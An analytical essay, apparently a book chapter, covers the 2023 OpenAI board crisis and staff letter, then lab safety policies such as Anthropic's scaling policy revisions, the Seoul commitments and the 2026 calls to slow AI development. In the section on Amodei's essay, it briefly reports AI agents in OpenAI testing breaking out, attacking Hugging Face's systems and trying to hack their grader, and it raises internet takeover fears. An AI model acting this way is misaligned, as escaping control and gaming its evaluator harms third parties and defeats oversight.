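Loyalty to Altman could explain some of what the staff did, but it doesn't explain every signature. It fits the first day well, because Brockman resigned within hours, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. It also fits the hearts on X. But Murati signed after supplying much of the case against Altman. Sutskever signed after voting to dismiss him, and still said at the trial that he had supported the decision because a company cannot achieve anything grand if its executives lack correct information.

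A third signer, Rosie Campbell, worked on AI safety at OpenAI. In the letter, employees threatened to move to Microsoft, but she told the jury that she had signed only because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without Altman and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The signers also demanded the removal of directors whose safety experience she valued, and after Altman returned, she worried that the new directors lacked that experience.

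Lawyers called these three because they had unusual roles or were useful to one side, so they are not a fair sample of 747 people. They do show that signing the letter could mean something very different from supporting Altman, and that the number of signatures did not measure how many people would have left.

Employees would soon be able to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and many expected the deal to collapse if Altman stayed out. The amounts were large for some of them. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026, when the company was valued at $852 billion, that his stake was worth more than $50 million. If he held the same fraction of the company in 2023, his stake would have been worth about $5 million in the planned sale. Most of his colleagues probably had less, because he had been at OpenAI since at least early 2018.

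Anyone who wanted to protect the share sale would have wanted the threat to leave to succeed without being carried out, because a mass departure would have wrecked the value of the shares. Money therefore explains the demand that Altman return better than it explains a willingness to go to Microsoft. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion in 2026, said that on the Saturday he had not been concerned about losing his equity. His word is the only evidence for that, and he had good reason not to admit such a concern.

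The best test would compare the order in which people signed with how many shares they held, but nobody has published those figures. The figures might still be hard to interpret, because the employees with the most shares had often been there longest and may have been closest to Altman.

Some employees may have signed for fear of standing out, since Altman and his allies could see who had not signed if he came back. This fear can hardly explain the first few hundred signatures. When 270 names were missing, an employee could plausibly have been asleep or travelling, but when only 23 were missing, each one was easy to notice. The risk of not signing therefore grew as the list did, much as in Kuran's model of people who hide what they think.

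Most of the evidence for pressure to sign is the count itself. Signatures from 97% of the workforce in a day suggest some pressure, because people rarely agree so completely. But the count would be the same if 97% of employees sincerely thought that Altman's return was the least bad outcome. Reporters learned that staff had pressed Sutskever to change sides over the weekend, but he was a director with a vote, so this is weak evidence of whether anyone pressed ordinary engineers to sign.

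**Belief that the company was about to collapse.** Campbell and Sutskever both gave this reason under oath, and texts from the time support it. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to make a public statement soon, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had started a rival lab. Her message is stronger evidence than testimony given more than two years later, because she was writing privately and had no trial in mind.

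The belief that most employees would leave was partly self-fulfilling. An employee who held it had little reason to stay, and each new signature made a mass departure look more likely. Microsoft's offer made one more likely still because, like the unconditional host in the model of journal boards, Microsoft would take anyone who wanted to join. An employee therefore did not have to worry about being left without a job if few others followed.

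The signers complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests. Nadella also testified that he never got clarity about the lack of candour.

Silence becomes more damaging as time passes. Suppose an employee thought on Friday that there was a 60% chance the board had a good reason. She also thought a board with a good reason had a 70% chance of explaining it by Sunday, and a board without one would stay silent. By Sunday night she has heard nothing. The chance that the board has a good reason and has stayed silent is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and the chance that it has no good reason is 40%. She should now lower her estimate that the board had a good reason from 60% to about 31% (18/58), even though nobody has told her anything in Altman's favour.

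She then sees Murati's name at the top of the letter and Sutskever's further down. Because they knew more about the board's case than anyone else on the staff, she could naturally conclude that it had proved unfounded. As far as the testimony shows, both still believed the complaints. Murati stood by her criticisms in her deposition, although she called them "completely management related". If their signatures started an informational cascade, the employees who followed them had a mistaken impression of what the two knew.

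Toner blamed Murati in particular, testifying that she had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to it. Murati had not wanted to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, but in Toner's view only Murati could do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise that "she was the wind". Toner was not a neutral judge, because she had lost her board seat in the affair. But events support her view, since the board had chosen Murati as successor and the staff cited Murati's replacement as one of their grievances.

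These explanations probably applied to different people at different times. Loyalty and anger at the silence are the most likely reasons for the early signatures, while fear of standing out could have mattered only towards the end. Fear of collapse could have mattered throughout. Nobody ran an anonymous survey on the Monday or has published interviews with the 23 who did not sign, so there is no way to estimate how many people signed for each reason.

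The signatures were very weak evidence about whether Altman had misled the board. Hardly any of the signers had seen the memo, and those who had seen the evidence in it did not change their minds about that evidence.

### Why the directors gave way

Sutskever was the only director to sign the letter. According to Piedmont Exedra, when he was asked at the trial why he had reversed himself, he said he was concerned that the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary", he said, meaning a last desperate attempt. He added that he had put his life into the company. In his deposition, he admitted that he had misjudged the staff and had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

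His change of mind did not give Altman a majority. The board had four members left, so reinstating Altman also required the votes of two of the other three. Their reasons are harder to establish, but their position was certainly worse by Tuesday than on Saturday, since the merger talks had failed and almost every employee had a job offer from Microsoft.

The directors' statement on Sunday that they stood firmly by the decision should have made it hard for them to back down, but they did so two days later. The embarrassment of retreating was small compared with the possible loss of a company that investors valued at $86 billion. It may have been even smaller because the people most likely to see the reversal, OpenAI's staff and investors, were demanding it.

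The staff's threat was a weak commitment, because the letter said only that signers "may choose to resign," which left all of them free to stay. The directors could not find out how many would leave without letting it happen. But the threat could be serious without all 747 signers meaning it. If only half did, the company would still have lost about 373 people, probably including many of its best researchers.

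### Could the board have done better?

Sutskever told the court that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". Nadella called Altman's dismissal "amateur city", although he was hardly impartial, since Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI.

The usual reply is that the directors had to act secretly and quickly. Their majority depended on one vote. In October Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, which Sutskever thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed her position with Altman and at one point supported asking her to leave. If she had gone, the others would have had three votes out of five, and adding one director friendly to Altman would have left them with three out of six, no longer a majority. A warning to Altman could have given him time to arrange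 this.

That is a good reason for hiding the plan until the vote, but it does not explain why the directors said so little afterwards, when Altman already knew. It also does not explain why they prepared so little, since the four of them had kept a memo secret and could have done the same with a draft statement.

The directors could have published their reasons on Friday. A few dated examples would have given employees evidence to weigh against the talk of a coup, and outsiders could easily have understood the exchange about the safety review. But much of the evidence was second-hand. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and said at his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If Kwon had publicly contradicted the account, the board would have been worse off than it was with its vague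 statement. Publishing would also have exposed Murati as a source and might have led to a lawsuit.

Talking first to the people Sutskever's memo suggested would have helped the board, but each conversation would have been another chance for Altman to find out. As a compromise, the directors might have announced on Friday that an outside law firm would interview the people involved and report by a fixed date. This would not have satisfied everyone, but it would have given undecided employees a reason to wait before signing. The board eventually got such an investigation, after the directors who could have used it had left.

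Preparing a successor would have been much less risky, because Murati already knew about the complaints. The board announced on Friday that it had "the utmost confidence" in her and expected a "seamless transition", but it had not secured her support. Before the vote, the directors could have asked her whether she would tell the staff that she had shared their concerns. If she had agreed and done so on Friday, signing the letter on Monday would have embarrassed her badly. If she had refused, they would have learned on Thursday that their plan would probably fail, while they could still call it off.

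Talking to Microsoft beforehand was the most dangerous option, because Nadella worked closely with Altman and might have warned him at once. But the directors could have briefed Nadella fully an hour before the announcement, when it was too late for Altman to stop the vote. Even a convincing explanation might not have kept Microsoft from offering jobs, since it wanted to protect its investment, which was mostly in OpenAI's researchers. By Monday Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was also recruiting, offering to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV.

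## Safety policies as public promises

In November 2023, people at OpenAI disagreed about what Sam Altman had done and about what would justify dismissing him. When a lab with a published safety policy faces a dispute over a dangerous model, it should not have to argue about what would justify holding the model back. The lab has already announced which abilities would make it do so, before anyone knew which model would have them or how much money that model would bring in.

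### A default set in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies in 2023, called them if-then commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has a certain capability, the lab must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready.

In his main example, the capability is expert advice on weapons. The rule applies if the model's help would give a malicious person a substantial chance (say, over 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, assuming that person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The lab may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A lab that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

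People who disagree about the danger can all accept such a rule. Those who expect the capability soon think it will soon lead to safeguards, while those who doubt the capability will ever arrive expect the lab to do little more than run tests.

The rule also changes what happens if nobody gives way. In the invented dispute between the chief executive and the chair, if both held out, the result was an open crisis worth 0 to each. Suppose the lab has a policy that a model above a stated threshold stays unreleased until outside testers have finished. If both hold out, the lab waits, which is worth 1 to her and 4 to him. He does best by holding out whatever she does (4 against 1 if she holds out, 4 against 3 if she gives way), and she gains nothing by resisting him. If the model is below the threshold, the default favours her.

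This assumes she cannot get the board to amend the policy. If she can, the policy binds the lab only as much as the directors mind the embarrassment of changing it.

Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises should not be relied on "to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also suggested that early policies could include "escape clauses" that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that had made none was about to overtake it.

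### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would reduce its incentive to break the first promise.

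If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its policy, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, the company described the policy as unilateral and the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable part.

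The table compares three versions.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What a rival's behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0, September 2023** | To pause training or delay release until the required safeguards were ready | Nothing, short of an "extreme emergency" |
| **2.2, May 2025** | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own |
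| **3.0, February 2026** | To publish safety goals and risk reports, and to delay in two stated situations | Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

The exception for rivals was still a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If the company used it, it would have to admit how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) based the whole policy on how rivals behaved.

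Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

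A close race in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these two situations. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although the pressure to release early would be greatest then. The second promise is close to a conditional pledge, and like the conditional commitments between two bargainers discussed earlier, it works only if each side can check what the other is doing.

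### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said that parts of the original plan had worked. It had built better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons because its policy required them. It had put the third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version.

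But the thresholds were much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It added the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

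Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

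Some of this, particularly the experience with ambiguous tests, was new in 2026, but the argument about careless rivals was older. Anthropic had considered and rejected a form of that argument in 2023, and Karnofsky had proposed his escape clause in 2024. By 2026 he worked at Anthropic, where he argued for the new version.

### The case against the change

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. But he argued that people had relied on the promise when deciding where to work and which company to support, and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust. He expected the reversal to make future promises less believable, including promises between labs and governments. He also defended the audience cost, pointing out that public anger was the only thing enforcing the old policy, so the company could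 hardly treat that anger as a reason to make fewer promises.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, with the approval of its board and after consulting the trust that picks most of the directors. But it had also written in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, said that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who preferred the new version, agreed that he and others had made the early commitments sound firmer than they were.

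Habryka also thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still wanted the company to be penalized for breaking its promise, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to be careful about making one. These views are consistent, because a penalty for reversals can discourage rash promises and still be too small to stop a company from dropping one that has turned out badly.

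The research centre GovAI was more sympathetic. Its researchers wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not follow. They liked the new reports but noted that these still depended largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The timing gives critics some further support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its latest model did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. So the company changed the rule before it clearly applied, but when there was good reason to think the rule soon might.

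### What the reversal cost

The harm to Anthropic is hard to measure, partly because two events happened to fall close together. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Three days later, President Trump's administration began to cut the company off from government work because it had refused to drop a different promise, about military uses of its models. Counts of resignations, job applications or new customers that spring would include reactions to both events.

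In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If that is right, Anthropic should have lost some recruits when it dropped a well-known one. The best evidence would be a comparison of the reasons safety researchers and other engineers gave for leaving or turning down offers, but outsiders cannot see those records.

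A business that uses Claude to write software loses nothing directly when Anthropic weakens a promise about future models, so it has little reason to join a boycott. Anthropic listed its shares nine months after the reversal, which suggests that the reversal did no disastrous commercial damage, but a smaller loss would not be visible in such a fast-growing business.

Critics said labs had used voluntary safety policies to argue against stricter laws when governments were more willing to pass them. Anthropic said the policies had helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Both claims are hard to test because they depend on what governments would otherwise have done. California's law, SB 53, allows the state to fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document, so rewriting its voluntary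 policy did not necessarily change its legal duties.

GovAI's worry that other labs will copy Anthropic is the easiest to check, since labs publish their policies and the dates of each change. However, OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a similar clause in another lab's policy today would not show that the lab had copied Anthropic.

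Mowshowitz said in April 2026 that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. On 30 November the company announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is some evidence that the company will hold a model back without a binding rule. But its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the announcement is little evidence of whether it would delay a model if investors strongly objected.

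### Google and the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other AI companies agreed to publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks.

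Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a model card, a developer's summary of its tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including checks by the UK government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

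The wording doesn't settle who was right. The companies had set no deadline for publishing test results and had not agreed whether an experimental public release counted as deployment. A company could satisfy the sentence about outsiders by explaining that none had taken part. The parliamentarians had a reasonable complaint about the spirit of the promise, since a safety document is most useful before people start using the model. But they could not point to a sentence Google had plainly broken, and they had no power to punish the company.

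They could complain only because anyone could see that the release had happened and the document was missing. To learn about the tests themselves, they mostly depend on what a lab reports. Anthropic reviewed its own record in 2024 and found several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and had not designed one set of tests to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but the judgment that they posed minimal risk was its own.

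The most systematic outside scoring covers an earlier set of promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was only about 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Because the grades depend on disclosure, a zero may reflect secrecy about security rather than poor security.

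If-then commitments are harder to assess, because nobody can tell whether a lab has kept one until its condition is met. The clearest test so far is Anthropic's third safety level, which the company applied even though it was unsure whether the threshold had been reached.

### The limits on military use

Anthropic's other disputed promise was about how customers could use its models. During contract talks, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the company to remove some restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

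On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the U.S. government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. According to the German broadcaster DW, Amodei said that the company did not believe the action was "legally sound" and saw "no choice but to challenge it in court".

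The government had relied on two laws, which led to separate court cases, as the law firm A&O Shearman explained in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under one law on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to block the designation under the other law but agreed that the case needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

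In late August Lin ruled for Anthropic again after seeing the government's evidence, which she called slim. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

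Although Anthropic had won its case in California, the Pentagon was still treating it as blacklisted. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, said in early September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its suppliers. He may have been relying on the second law.

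Anthropic kept this promise the same week it gave up the other, even though the argument about rivals applied to both. The Pentagon could buy from other AI companies, so Anthropic's refusal alone would not prevent either use. One difference is that the military limits named two recognisable uses and did not depend on a disputed measurement of what a model could do. Another is that the government openly demanded the change and threatened the company. Giving way would have been an obvious retreat, while a company can present a rewritten safety policy as an improvement.

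Anthropic also risked different losses by keeping each promise. The blacklisting threatened its government business and its sales to contractors, but the company could still build more capable models. If it had paused training indefinitely, it might have lost its place at the frontier. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss for some principles, but weaker evidence that it would stop training while its competitors continued.

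### Too rigid or too loose

Anthropic's first safety policy had clear rules that the company later found unworkable, partly because it had deliberately designed its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Early warnings are sensible, but they produce false alarms, which make a rule easier to abandon.

Suppose releasing a model is worth 50 to a lab. Amending the rule to allow the release would cost it 60 in lost trust if the public believed the warning, but only 20 if the public blamed a faulty test. If people think there is a probability x that the test was faulty, the lab can expect a penalty of

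60 − 40x

This is more than 50 only if x is below 25%. Once people think more than one warning in four is false, the lab does better to amend the rule, even when the current warning is real. Better tests would therefore make the promise more binding as well as more accurate.

A loose rule has a different weakness. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated safety officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it if the company's case depends heavily on risks that rivals are creating anyway. All of them could honestly make a decision that outsiders thought was terrible, and nobody could show that they had broken the policy. Amodei's remark that he could extend the November delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" also leaves the standard to the company, although it gives a date.

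Version 3.0 is more precise about what Anthropic must publish. It must issue a risk report every three to six months, so anyone can notice a late one. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These rules can remain in place as new facts about AI emerge because they don't specify what the company must conclude, but this also means they can require Anthropic to explain a dangerous release without being able to prevent it.

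The safety goals are also public and often have dates. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build a better system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the system in October 2026. The company calls such goals nonbinding, so missing one would be embarrassing but would not delay a model.

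How easily a lab can amend its rules matters as much as how strict they are. After finishing its tests three days late in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, when it first had to apply its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to guard against. It argued that theft by a few employees added little to the risk from weapons, which came mainly from many people using an unguarded model. Both explanations are plausible, but the timing invites suspicion because the company changed the first rule just after missing it and the second just before having to meet it. A lab could avoid that suspicion by applying amendments only to models it had not yet begun to train.

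## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it argued that a careful company could not slow the industry alone. Over the following months, people at several labs called publicly for ways to slow down together. Some of them made promises that outsiders could check by December, and the companies had kept some of these promises much better than others.

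### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the option to slow AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet.

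The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later reached 1,171. About a third of the signers, 394, worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. The first names on the list included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the AI company Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

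The signers promised nothing, so nobody could later accuse them of breaking their word. Their request was mild enough for people with different views to support it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down, but someone who only wanted the government to prepare for the possibility could sign too. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees wanted a slowdown.

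Signing was safer at some companies than at others. Engineers at Anthropic could see their chief executive's name on the list. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg said the same day that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". A signature from Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, is therefore better evidence of conviction than one from a junior employee at Anthropic.

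John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Senior people at each lab may already have suspected that their rivals were worried. After July, they could see their rivals' names on the statement and knew that their rivals could see theirs. Schulman also hoped that the labs would start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government.

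### Nine hours on 12 September

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years.

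Coxon's resignation was a sunk cost, since he gave up his job whatever the company did next. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, although it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Hubinger agreed with the warning but stayed, so the two seem to have disagreed about how to act on it.

A few days later, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the times of the replies. Elon Musk, who heads the lab SpaceXAI, wrote an hour after the essay appeared that "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but that the details "need working through".

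Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

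He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

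Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wrote that pacing meant companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, without halting training or technical progress. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

The table sorts what the four men said that day. Altman's remark about the stock market comes from an interview released the same Saturday.

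| | Promise | Condition | Who could detect a breach | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei, on evaluators** | Employee-like access | None | The evaluators | Embarrassment |
| **Amodei, on pace** | None yet; he proposed shared limits | Other companies and the government would have to join | Nobody, until the limits exist | None |
| **Altman, on evaluators** | Employee-like access | None | The evaluators | Embarrassment |
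| **Altman, on the stock market** | No listing in 2026 | None | Anyone | Embarrassment |
| **Musk and Hassabis** | None | None | Nobody | None |

The two promises about evaluators tied the companies' hands, because breaking them would bring a penalty. The statements by the four about slowing down were closer to cheap talk, because nobody had defined "slow" and a lab could continue at full speed while still claiming to be careful.

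Delaying the stock market listing required a more immediate sacrifice because OpenAI gave up the money it could have raised. But Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead. Altman's reason was that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay may have protected that work from shareholders, but it did not by itself slow the development of new models.

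Nine hours is very little time to study a plan for a whole industry. Coordination fits better than an informational cascade, which is unlikely because each of these men had evidence from his own lab and didn't need to rely on Amodei's. A chief executive who called for a slowdown while his rivals said nothing might alarm his investors, but by 12.30 Altman could see that two of his main rivals had already called for one.

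Berkowitz suggested that the companies may also have hoped a milder plan of their own would prevent stricter action by Congress. Members of Congress wanted to crack down on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause.

The 2026 calls only partly fit the race to speak first that game theorists describe. The speakers already had evidence of danger, since the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier and outsiders had investigated it. But they committed themselves to a direction before anyone had worked out what following it would require. Going first also let Amodei choose a test that his own company was well placed to pass, because Anthropic had already spent a year working with METR, the nonprofit evaluator he named as an example.

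### "They could just stop"

Critics of the July statement had already raised the main objections. The Next Web quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs slowed down.

How far either objection holds depends on how far ahead the slower party is. Suppose a leading lab is L months ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by d months. If the rival continues at its old speed, the best model in the world arrives later by only

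min(d, L)

months, meaning the smaller of the two numbers. A lab that is two months ahead can hold the frontier back by six weeks if it delays by six weeks. If it stops for a year, the rival catches up after two months and then sets the pace.

So Sinofsky was right that a company can slow down by itself, but stopping altogether does little more than use up its lead. The formula leaves out some effects that could matter. The rival might speed up by hiring the stopped lab's researchers, or slow down because it no longer has a leader to copy. A lab might also stop because it doesn't want to cause the harm itself, whatever its rivals do.

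If all the American companies slow down together, L becomes their lead over China. Amodei wrote in September that if they slowed by more than this lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. In November he added that the United States had other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Restrictions on chip exports, which Amodei supports, would allow a longer delay in this model if they lengthen the American lead.

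Late on 12 September, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Trent similarly wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" against competitors.

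Sacks's dare is a reasonable test, but failing it would prove less than he suggested. Slowing down voluntarily is good evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to slow itself first. Carrying on is only weak evidence of bad faith, since a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might also refuse to go first because a rival could overtake it.

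Amodei later proposed that any federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones, and he opposed weakening the companies' liability for harm. A company seeking favourable regulation would be more likely to ask for a single lenient law and protection from lawsuits. But a company gives up nothing by describing an ideal law, so Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence of its aims.

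Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself at all, particularly when Amodei's company was winning the race. He granted that the concern was genuine. In a newsletter on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic went ahead with the listing in November. Amodei passed up a chance to make a visible sacrifice, but this does not show that he was insincere, because he had never promised to wait.

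### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. A company may decide on its own to produce less, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour does not support a conspiracy claim without facts that suggest an agreement. The subscribers therefore need to show more than several executives expressing the same opinion on the same day. Evidence that the four had discussed the essay beforehand would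 help the subscribers, and such a discussion would also explain why the endorsements came so quickly.

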